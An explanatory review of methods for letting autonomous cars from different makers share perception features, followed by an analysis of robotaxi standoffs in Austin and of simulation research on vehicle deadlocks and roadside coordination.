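AttFusion scored 36.6 with each of three different partner encoders, so it may not have been using their resized features at all, even though it seems to handle them best. CoBEVT did use the mismatched features, and they almost destroyed its ability to locate objects accurately.

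Mismatched features don't always lower performance. On simulated data, a VoxelNet car with the DiscoNet module scored 41.0 with a VoxelNet partner and 63.8 with a PointPillars partner whose features were only resized. Han and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the features. The partner's quality may also have mattered, since two PointPillars cars scored 82.3 with the same module.

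### Retraining the newcomer's encoder

One remedy is to make every newcomer produce features in a common format. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*, do this with a method called HEAL. It starts with a founding group of cars that share one encoder. Their engineers train the encoder, a fusion module and a detection head together. For each cell, the fusion module estimates a score sⱼ for how likely car j's features are to show an object there, and it weights the cars' features Fⱼ accordingly:

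fused features = Σⱼ wⱼFⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If the cyclist's cell scores 2 for the car with the clear view and 0 for the car behind the van, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The module repeats this at several scales, from fine to coarse cells.

A company that wants to join attaches the founders' fusion module and detection head to its own encoder. It keeps those two parts fixed and trains only the encoder on object detection, using its own recordings. Because the other parts don't change, the encoder has to learn to produce features they can use. The founders don't have to retrain anything, and the companies' cars don't have to record the same street at the same time.

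But retraining the encoder can ruin the newcomer's own driving if the driving policy stays the same, so the company would have to retrain and revalidate the policy or run a second encoder just for messages. Wang, Xu and Tan (2026) point out in *GT-Space* that a car might end up maintaining several encoders to work with different partners.

Researchers disagree about HEAL's effect on privacy. Lu and colleagues say that a company can train locally and keep its model private. Maleki and Radha object that the method needs access to the newcomer's parameters. Whether the newcomer has to share them depends on who does the training. If the newcomer's own engineers do it, they reveal nothing about their encoder's design, but the founders have to hand over working copies of their fusion module and detection head.

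### Translating features after they arrive

The receiving car can instead translate the incoming features itself, so the sender's encoder doesn't have to change. In Xu and colleagues' method, MPDA, a small trained network first resizes the incoming feature map to fit the receiver's grid. A Transformer then compares the incoming features with the receiver's own and converts them to resemble the receiver's. During training, a classifier learns to distinguish the translated features from the receiver's own, and the translator learns to produce features that the classifier mistakes for the receiver's.

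A translator trained only to fool the classifier could turn the sender's features for a cyclist into features that look like the receiver's for a parked van. MPDA therefore also trains the translator to reduce detection errors, so that the rewritten features match what is on the street. On V2XSet, a simulated dataset, MPDA improved the detection accuracy of an existing fusion module by at least 8%, even when the partner's encoder had settings that never appeared in training.

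Using a separate translator for every partner takes more resources as the number of companies grows. PolyInter, the method in *One is Plenty* (2024), uses one interpreter network for all partners and tunes a prompt, an extra set of learned numbers, for each new partner. The interpreter is large. Han and colleagues count 46.2 million parameters in PolyInter, compared with 6.1 million in MPDA.

Han and colleagues argue that forcing one encoder's features into another's format adds noise and loses information. Their method, CoDS, changes both cars' features instead. It resizes the incoming feature map, then passes each car's map through a separate module that removes encoder-specific content. Both maps then go through a shared module. The training objective favors outputs that are easy to match when they come from the same scene and hard to match when they come from different scenes.

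Matching the two maps could also discard information that appears in only one of them, such as a cyclist whom only one car can see, and this information is what makes collaboration useful. Training for detection accuracy counteracts this loss by penalizing the system for each object it misses. However, all of Han and colleagues' encoders used lidar, so their tests don't show whether the method would preserve something that only a camera can detect, such as the colour of a traffic light.

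Much of the improvement came from the simplest part of CoDS, which replaces fixed resizing with a trained linear layer and interpolation. With DiscoNet and a SECOND partner, this change raised the score from 28.8 to 39.6, and the rest of CoDS raised it to 46.5. When boxes had to overlap by only 50%, the trained layer accounted for 94% of the total gain. The other parts of CoDS mattered more for placing boxes precisely.

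### Using labelled objects as the reference

The methods described so far use some network's features as the standard, so a partner that matches them may also reproduce their faults. Wang and colleagues' GT-Space takes its standard from human-labelled scenes. For each labelled object, a small network encodes the position, size, direction and category, and writes the result into every grid cell the object covers. The resulting map, F_GT, describes the objects the labellers recorded, regardless of what any car's sensors detected.

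Each type of car then gets one projector, η, which learns to minimise

‖F_GT − η(F)‖

where F is the map from that car's own encoder. The encoder stays fixed. A shared fusion network learns to combine different pairs of projected maps, and the cars no longer need the labels once training ends.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, with two lidar cars and two camera cars, each using a different encoder. They scored the results with the same 70% overlap rule.

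| Receiving car | Alone | Exchanging object lists | HEAL | GT-Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, SECOND | 61.4 | 69.0 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Lidar, PointPillars | 62.0 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| Camera, EfficientNet | 35.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 75.8 |
| Camera, ResNet50 | 33.7 | 69.0 | 73.3 | 75.0 |

The first camera car gained 40.4 points from GT-Space, but exchanging object lists alone would have given it 33.6 of them. For the first lidar car, lists provided 7.6 of the 20 points. So a car with weak perception gets most of the benefit from knowing what its partners detected, while a car with good perception gains more from their features than from their object lists.

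When the researchers removed the projectors and fused the raw features directly, the first lidar car scored 68.3. That was still better than driving alone, but it kept only about a third of the gain.

Of the feature methods, GT-Space comes closest to rewarding cars for being right rather than for agreeing with each other. But its standard is only as good as the labels, and it leaves out any detail they omit, such as the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, even if a company's encoder had captured it.

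### Smaller adapters

Maleki and Radha reduced the amount of training that each newcomer requires. Faster-HEAL keeps HEAL's common space but freezes the newcomer's encoder. It trains a small network to match the size of the two maps, retrains the part that scores cells for objects, and adds a learned correction P to the incoming map. A full correction would need one number for each channel c in each cell (h, w). On a grid of 128 by 256 cells with 64 channels, that is about 2.1 million numbers. Faster-HEAL builds the correction from three much smaller tables:

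P(c, h, w) = Σᵣ A(r, c) B(r, h) D(r, w)

With r running from 1 to 8, the same correction needs only 8 × (64 + 128 + 256) = 3,584 numbers.

*HETEROPROMPT*, a second paper by Maleki and Radha (2026), multiplies features by learned factors as well as adding corrections, once before resizing the map and once after. They tested both methods on OPV2V-H, a simulated dataset with more varied sensors. The receiving car had a 64-beam lidar, and three newcomers joined in turn.

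| Cars that have joined | Alone | Object lists | HEAL | Faster-HEAL | HeteroPROMPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera car | 60.6 | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| Also a 32-beam lidar car | 60.6 | 68.5 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Also a second camera car | 60.6 | 68.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 84.0 |

HEAL trained between 1.1 million and 15 million parameters for each newcomer, while Faster-HEAL trained 113,000 and HeteroPROMPT 64,000. The differences in accuracy are less reliable. When Maleki and Radha reran HEAL with their own training settings, its score with the first camera car rose from the published 72.6 to 78.3. This 5.7-point rise is about four times Faster-HEAL's 1.4-point lead over the rerun HEAL. All three methods performed about equally well, but the small adapters required training far fewer parameters.

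Exchanging lists with the first camera car slightly lowered the score. When two cars' boxes overlap, a common procedure keeps the box with the higher confidence. It could therefore discard a well-placed lidar box and keep a worse one from an overconfident camera detector.

### Exchanging a map between world models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, propose that robots exchange a small alignment map, which converts one robot's representations into another's format. Their networks are world models, which learn to make predictions about their surroundings. Each one sees part of an image and predicts its own representation of a hidden part. The researchers trained pairs of networks separately on different views, then showed both networks matching scenes and fitted a single matrix W:

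z₂ ≈ Wz₁

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two networks' representations of the same scene, each a list of 384 numbers. W therefore has 384 × 384 = 147,456 entries and occupies about 0.6 megabytes. The robots would need to exchange it only once, unless one of the networks changed. With W, a robot could also use a simple classifier trained by another robot, without further training.

On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, one network learned from a car's front camera and another from its rear camera. W predicted 85% of the variation in the second network's representations on new scenes. A front view can't show a cyclist behind the car, so W presumably captured what the two views had in common, such as the weather or the type of street.

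A control experiment is another reason for caution about the 85%. On photographs of toys, the same figure was 89%, and it was still 62% after the researchers scrambled every pixel. Their measure of whether the two networks put the same scenes close together fell much further, from 0.87 to 0.28, so it is better evidence that the networks learned similar structure.

No robots exchanged anything in these experiments. The networks in each pair shared a design and a training objective, and each representation summarised a whole image. Unlike the bird's-eye-view maps, these summaries do not show where on the street a hidden cyclist is, which a car would need to know.

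### Asking questions instead

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTACT* that cars don't need to align their features fully. They compare the cars to two people who have drawn the same scene, one with a computer and one by hand. Either person can say whether there is a building at a certain spot without redrawing the picture in the other's style.

With INTACT, the receiving car rather than the sender selects what to exchange. It generates up to 512 queries, each for a particular place. Most cover places where the car has tentatively detected an object, and the others cover places where it has little evidence, such as the area behind the van. Partners return their features for those places only. For each query, the car selects the reply that fits best and adds it to its own map, and a gate controls how much weight each reply gets. Once trained, the car can accept new kinds of partner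 without further training.

INTACT's partners reply with numbers from their own encoders, so part of the compatibility problem remains. By contrast, any company's system could give a yes-or-no answer to a question such as "Is there a cyclist at this spot?"

The results on OPV2V-H leave it unclear whether the replies helped. Li, Yuan and colleagues report that the car scored 80.1 with each of three different partners and 80.4 alone. They take the small gap as a sign that unfamiliar partners do little harm, but it could also mean that the car hardly used the replies. Maleki and Radha reported only 60.6 for a lone car of the same type, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

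V2X-Real, a collection of real recordings, provides better evidence. When boxes had to overlap by 50%, the score rose from 67.8 with one partner to 71.2 with two and 72.1 with three, so the additional partners contributed. All the partners used lidar.

### Agreeing only on objects

Object-level standards extend the argument against alignment. SAE J3224, from the engineering body SAE International, defines a message for sharing detected objects, and the European standards body ETSI defines a similar collective perception message. The sender describes each object by properties such as its type, position and speed, and indicates how accurate these are. The ETSI message can also describe the area that the sender's sensors cover, which helps a receiver distinguish a place where the sender detected no cyclist from one it couldn't see.

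Two companies can use such a message even if their encoders have nothing in common. They need to agree on units, coordinates and categories, which the standard specifies. This is the simplest form of response agreement. The companies may still categorize the same road user differently, for example someone on an electric scooter.

Lists also leave out any information that the message format has no field for. If the oncoming car's encoder registers that the cyclist is about to swing out, a list with only type, position and speed won't show this until the cyclist starts to do it. A standard could add a field for predicted paths, but the companies would then have to agree on what a prediction means.

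### Bandwidth, privacy, trust and new makers

Uncompressed features can need more bandwidth than raw data. One of Han and colleagues' PointPillars maps contains about 8.7 million numbers (256 × 96 × 352), which take up 35 megabytes at four bytes each. A lidar sweep of 100,000 points, with four numbers per point, would take 1.6 megabytes. Feature exchange saves bandwidth only if the sender compresses the map or selects a few cells. INTACT's queries reduce the traffic about sixteenfold, and CodeFilling, which sends short codes from a shared codebook, reduces it about 160-fold in the same comparison. A list of 50 objects at 40 bytes each would take two kilobytes.

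Privacy is harder to compare. Raw images can show faces and number plates, while a list of detected objects reveals little else. Features may reveal the sender's technology. In *HETEROPROMPT*, the receiver identifies the sender's type of model from the features alone, with one error in a test with eight types. Maleki and Radha count this as a privacy benefit because the sender doesn't have to declare its sensors or model, but a rival could work out some of the same information from the messages. Some of the eight types differed only in the dataset, so the classifier may have picked up differences between the scenes instead of between the models.

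A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that its contents are correct. If a list of detected objects includes a cyclist on a stretch of road that the receiver's own lidar shows to be empty, the receiver can treat the report as doubtful. The receiver can't check a feature map this way before fusion, because the map doesn't list objects in a readable form. Engineers could instead run the detector with and without the incoming features, and treat any object that appears only with them as unconfirmed. In INTACT, the gate's minimum setting is 0.08, so even a poor reply has some effect on the receiver's map.

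An honest sender can also be wrong about its own position or heading. A one-degree heading error shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres, enough to put a cyclist on the wrong side of a lane line. Han and colleagues found that some methods did worse than a car on its own when position errors were large enough, although CoDS did not. Delay has a similar effect, since a cyclist riding at five metres a second travels 2.5 metres in half a second. Lu and colleagues consider object lists especially vulnerable to both problems.

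Exchanging features also affects whether the cars make the same mistakes. If one car misses a pedestrian and the other detects her, a message can correct the first car. If one car reports a cyclist who isn't there, both may brake. The cars agree more often in either case, but only the first message makes them more accurate. HEAL could have a less obvious drawback, because encoders trained to work with the same fixed detection head might come to miss the same objects. None of these papers measured error correlation before and after alignment.

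Adding a new maker takes more work than the number of trained parameters suggests. To train an adapter, the receiving company needs examples of the new maker's features together with labelled objects, so the two companies have to cooperate first. The new maker's next software update could then make the adapter useless. If each pair of companies had its own translators, one company's update could affect every translator to or from its cars. With a common space, the update would affect only one projector or adapter, and INTACT is meant to avoid retraining altogether. An object list keeps working after an update as long as the new software still fills in the same fields correctly.

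### How much of this runs on public roads

None of these feature-exchange studies had cars act on each other's features in live traffic. The OPV2V, OPV2V-H and V2XSet datasets are simulated. V2V4Real and V2X-Real were recorded on real roads, but the researchers ran their networks on the recordings afterwards. Maleki and Radha's *HETEROPROMPT* leaves real deployment, lost messages and unseen sensors to future work. None of the encoders came from a robotaxi company.

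Some production cars already send simpler messages. In 2019, Volkswagen began selling cars in Europe that broadcast their position and hazard warnings. These messages mostly describe the sender, not the other road users that its sensors detect. Carmakers and road authorities have also tried collective perception messages, which do describe those road users, in European pilot projects.

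## Standoffs between robotaxis of different companies

Robotaxis from rival companies don't exchange features or object lists when they meet, so each has to predict what the others will do from how they move. People in Austin, Texas, have filmed or photographed several encounters in which the cars blocked each other.

### Three cases from Austin

A video that spread online in late October 2026 shows a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The fullest written account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which a user uploaded to the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). According to this account, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on and the Cybercab became stuck with them. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room and came forward again several times, without freeing any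 of the cars.

Herger (2026) had posted the video a day earlier in *First Robotaxi Triell* and called it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two robotaxis. Neither account quotes any of the companies or explains how the standoff ended.

Austin was a likely place for such a meeting because, according to 凤凰网, it is the only city where all three companies carry passengers. Waymo had about 250 cars there, Zoox had operated downtown since March, and the Cybercab had opened to the public on September 4, less than eight weeks before the video appeared.

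The account of the November case comes from one passenger's photos and posts. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Chase Dowling was riding in a Cybercab when a Waymo stopped nose to nose with it, while a second Waymo waited right behind the Cybercab. The photos show the three cars in these positions, but only Dowling's posts explain how they got there. He wrote that the Waymo in front had turned right at the light "directly into the wrong lane".

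An earlier clip shows a Tesla robotaxi and a Waymo facing each other at a narrow opening in Austin. According to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*, the Tesla gave way after five minutes, and many viewers suspected that a remote operator had stepped in.

These cases show that standoffs happen but not how often, because people rarely film two robotaxis passing each other smoothly. The companies' logs could show what went wrong in each case, but Austin has little power to demand them. In 2017, Texas barred cities from regulating automated vehicles, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that new state rules would take effect in May. Any order to release the logs would probably have to come from the state or federal government.

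### Circles of waiting

Engineers define a deadlock with a wait-for graph, a diagram with an arrow from each vehicle to any vehicle it is waiting for. There is a deadlock if the arrows form a loop. If Dowling's account is right, the Cybercab and the Waymo in front were waiting for each other, which makes a loop of two. The Waymo behind was also waiting for the Cybercab, and it made the deadlock harder to break because the Cybercab could no longer reverse.

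Herger reported 23 Waymos queued behind a van on Brannan Street, which was not a deadlock by this definition. Each Waymo was waiting for the vehicle ahead, but the van was not waiting for any of them. The queue could therefore clear as soon as the van drove away, whereas in a deadlock no vehicle moves until at least one changes its plan.

### Four causes of the same standstill

A video can show that each car is waiting for the other, but not why. Suppose the Waymo and the Zoox had met next to an empty parking space on the Zoox's side of the street. The Zoox could pull into the space, or the Waymo could reverse to the nearest corner. Each row of the table gives a pair of possible logs, one from each car, that would explain why neither moved.

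| Cause | Waymo's log | Zoox's log |
|---|---|---|
| Different perception | The space is free, so the Zoox can pull in. | A low post blocks the space, so the Waymo has to reverse. |
| Wrong predictions | The space is free. The Zoox will pull in within seconds. | The space is free. The Waymo will reverse within seconds. |
| Different conventions | The Zoox is staying put, but the car next to a space should move. | The Waymo is staying put, but the car nearer a corner should move. |
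| Too much caution | The Zoox should pull in. | The Zoox should pull in, but that would leave 20 cm of clearance and the minimum is 30 cm. |

A difference in perception would be the easiest cause to find. Engineers could compare the two cars' lists of objects and free spaces for the same moment and check whether each includes the post. More similar representations would also help most in this case, because if the networks were both right about the post, the cars would agree on which had to move.

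Engineers would need both companies' logs to find wrong predictions, because they would have to compare the path each car predicted for the other with the path the other's planner chose. Making the two networks' representations more similar would help only if one network had missed a visible clue, such as the angle of the other car's wheels. Otherwise, the network lacks information about the rival's driving policy rather than the street. Herger suggests that companies prepared their cars for the erratic behaviour of human drivers, and that robotaxis are erratic in a different way. If so, a company would gain more from recordings of rival robotaxis than from making its encoder more like its rivals' encoders.

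If the cars followed different conventions, their logs would contain matching descriptions of the street, and each car might even predict correctly that the other would stay put. The conflict would appear only in the planners, because each planner's convention would require the other car to move. A learned policy may not contain a written rule that engineers can look up, so they would have to replay the meeting in simulation and change one detail at a time, for instance by moving the corner closer to the Zoox, to see which change reverses the decision. The companies would need a common rule, since more similar encoders would not fix this. According to Digital Trends' *Can’t we all just drive along?*, the start-ups NuTonomy and Voyage each published a framework for how a self-driving car should act in situations such as arriving at a four-way stop, and hoped that other developers would build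 on it.

In the last row, the cars agree about everything, including which car should move. The Zoox's log would show that its planner evaluated the right manoeuvre and rejected it, and a replay with a smaller safety margin would end the standoff. Making the networks more alike would not resolve this standoff, and it could do harm if the less cautious network became more like the more cautious one.

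Some evidence for this cause comes from standoffs between cars of the same company. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 video in which two Waymos sat behind an Amazon van while a third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped with a fourth behind it. In a later case on a dead-end street in San Francisco, two Waymos touched and a third stopped facing them. Carscoops reports that an employee had to clear the street. Different conventions are unlikely to explain these standoffs, since all the cars came from one company. Banafa, an AI expert interviewed by California Insider, blamed overcautious cars that each act independently to stay safe, though he was commenting from outside the company and without the logs.

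Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas acknowledged a related problem at a federal safety forum, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). Waymos call for remote guidance when a traffic light isn't working. When a blackout cut the lights across a whole section of a city, the requests quickly overwhelmed the remote staff. Drutchas said the company had learned to identify when the extra caution is no longer appropriate, so that a car can treat the junction as a four-way stop and proceed without waiting for a reply.

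Excessive caution explains the October video less well, at least for the Waymo, if it kept edging forward. Edging forward would better fit a planner that gave the Waymo priority or predicted that the others would back away. The Cybercab's repeated reversing could mean that its plan kept changing as the Waymo moved, or that a remote operator was trying different things. In the November case, one car's mistake started the trouble, if Dowling is right about the lane. A Tesla network that represented the lanes the same way as the Waymo's might have made the same mistake.

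### Searching simulated traffic for deadlocks

Simulation lets researchers rule out some of these causes in advance. In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every car the true position of everything around it, so no car could misperceive the street. All the automated cars in a test also ran the same software, but they still deadlocked.

STCLocker is a program that searches for deadlocks by repeatedly altering simulated traffic. It starts with a few cars on a map, runs the simulation and checks for a circle of cars, each waiting for the next. It can't read the driving software's plans, so it infers them from the cars' motion. It counts one car as waiting for another if the first has stood still for five seconds and its predicted path, estimated from its motion just before it stopped, conflicts with the other's path in both space and time.

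If there is no circle, the program scores how close the cars came to one. Half of the score depends on how many times their paths cross. The other half depends on timing. For a place where paths cross, the timing score is

min over pairs of (|tᵢ − tⱼ| + vᵢ + vⱼ)

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the times at which two cars reach the place, in seconds, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their speeds there, in metres per second. Low scores mean that a deadlock is near. Two cars that arrive four seconds apart, each at 5 metres per second, score 14. The program can then start the later car two seconds sooner and the earlier car two seconds later, so that they arrive together. If their speeds don't change, the score falls to 10, and if they slow to a crawl for each other, it falls almost to zero. The program also tries new routes that cross more often, and it keeps the altered scenes with the lowest scores as starting points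 for the next round.

Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems. Roach is a network that learned to drive by trial and error. OpenCDA is made of separate modules, and its cars exchange messages to cooperate. Each search for deadlocks lasted two hours on each of four maps: a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. The researchers watched the recordings to confirm which suspected deadlocks were real. The table shows totals across the four maps, averaged over five repetitions.

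| Search method | Roach: suspected | Roach: confirmed | OpenCDA: suspected | OpenCDA: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest, an earlier tool | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

The results change somewhat when only confirmed deadlocks are counted. STCLocker found more than eight times as many in Roach as the next best method, but only 1.7 times as many in OpenCDA. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the suspected cases that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, but the two are almost level once false alarms are removed.

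Even cars built to cooperate can deadlock. In one OpenCDA case, a car slowed down during a motorway merge to join a group behind another car. The car in front slowed down too, to avoid the first car's predicted path, and both stopped.

Each simulation took about a minute, so random placement of the cars produced a real deadlock in roughly 1% of scenes for Roach and 4% for OpenCDA. These rates are not estimates for ordinary streets, because each scene put up to about six automated cars near the same junction. But they show that cars with identical software and perfect perception can still deadlock, even when the scenes aren't chosen to cause it. Like two identical cars meeting at a gap, the cars needed different roles to avoid a deadlock.

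### Resolving deadlocks from the roadside

CoSafe, which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) present in *COSAFE*, assigns those roles while the cars are driving. It is built around a roadside unit, a computer with its own sensors next to the street. Each car sends the unit its position, speed, planned path and a map of internal features. The unit combines these with its own view, predicts the next three seconds and checks for four dangers: a collision, a car running a stop sign or red light, a deadlock, and a car that has stalled for no reason. Cars in no danger follow their own plans, and the unit sends the others new paths that they must follow.

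A stopped car's current plan no longer shows its intended route, so CoSafe uses the path the car had planned just before it stopped. If two stalled cars' paths overlap, CoSafe treats each as waiting for the other. But overlap doesn't show which car is blocking the other, so two cars stuck one behind the other in a queue could also count as a deadlock if their earlier paths overlapped.

The unit evaluates several new paths for each car in danger, always including one in which the car simply brakes. It then searches for the combination with the lowest penalty in which no two paths conflict. When two cars' preferred paths cross, the car that would reach the crossing first gets priority. The unit stores this decision so that the cars don't swap roles a moment later.

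The researchers tested seven driving systems on 46 simulated routes, with two to eight automated cars on each. The systems ranged from the modular Autoware to CoLMDriver, whose cars negotiate through a language model. In the main test, all the automated cars on a route ran the same system. The seven systems had 56 deadlocks in total without CoSafe, including 21 for Autoware and 7 for CoLMDriver, and 18 in total with it.

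For three of the systems, the researchers also tested ARGUS, an earlier safety program that guards each car separately. The table gives deadlocks first and collisions second.

| System on every car | No safety program | ARGUS | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 4 / 21 | 6 / 10 | 1 / 2 |
| UniAD | 9 / 142 | 18 / 25 | 2 / 12 |
| VAD | 1 / 133 | 16 / 26 | 5 / 6 |
| Total | 14 / 296 | 40 / 61 | 8 / 20 |

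ARGUS prevented 235 collisions but added 26 deadlocks. This is direct evidence that excessive caution can cause deadlocks, since the only change was that each car protected itself better. It was still a good trade, because a deadlock is much less serious than a crash. With VAD, CoSafe similarly cut collisions from 133 to 6 while deadlocks rose from 1 to 5.

In a further experiment with TCP, the researchers replaced CoSafe's joint choice of paths with simpler rules. Under one rule, each conflicting car repeatedly had a 50% chance of braking for a random time. This led to 8 deadlocks and 26 collisions, more of both than TCP had with no safety program. Giving way in order of arrival led to only 2 deadlocks but still 18 collisions. In these tests, cars did better when an outside system decided who went first and kept to that decision, although random choice can break a tie in theory.

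The most relevant test for rival companies mixed three systems, TCP, UniAD and LMDrive, on the same routes. CoSafe reduced deadlocks from 6 to 2 and collisions from 51 to 9. Without CoSafe, traffic in which all the cars ran the same system had 4 deadlocks with TCP, 9 with UniAD and 10 with LMDrive, an average of 7.7, compared with 6 in the mixed traffic. The counts are small, but there is no sign that mixing the software made deadlocks more common. The mixed traffic did have more cars that stalled without waiting for anyone, with 18 cases compared with a same-system average of 12.

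CoSafe would be hard to introduce on real streets because it needs a unit wherever cars might block each other, and every company has to let that unit override its cars. About 16% of the interventions counted as unnecessary, because no violation followed within three seconds when the same software drove without CoSafe. Delaying the unit's messages by half a second raised TCP's deadlocks from 1 to 3. The test also did not cover incompatible features, because every car used the same additional encoder to produce the features it sent.

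Even with a roadside unit, CoSafe might not have freed the cars in the October video. It can't command a car to reverse, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining deadlocks to cars that were already too close to have a workable forward path. On a street with parked cars on both sides, one car may have to back up. CoSafe's test routes cover junctions, merging and lane changes, but neither they nor STCLocker's four maps include a street like that.

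### The 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge

Rival driving systems first shared a course in the Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Bryan Salesky, who helped build the winning car, recalled in Digital Trends that everyone had worried beforehand about how the systems would interact. He found the results "surprisingly human-like" and said the advanced systems handled other robotic traffic "without any issues".

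That recollection is too favourable, since the cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed during the final. The setting was also easier than Austin in some ways. The course was small and closely controlled, and every team knew that all the cars had to follow the same rules of the road, so a team could prepare for those rules even if it knew nothing about its rivals' software.

Salesky, by then head of the self-driving company Argo AI, used this experience to argue for letting companies build different systems. He said Argo had seen no adverse interactions with competitors' cars in Pittsburgh or the San Francisco Bay Area, at a time when few such cars were on the road. Deborah Hersman, then head of the US National Safety Council, argued in the same article that a single system for all cars would be more transparent and have clearer failure modes. A single system would remove differences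 in convention between companies, but cars could still deadlock, as the simulated cars with identical software and the Waymos in San Francisco did.

After the 2007 collision, the MIT and Cornell teams studied both cars' logs together. They traced the crash partly to a perception problem, trouble detecting slow-moving vehicles, and partly to a prediction problem, failure to anticipate what the other car would do. They could tell the two problems apart because they had the records from both cars.
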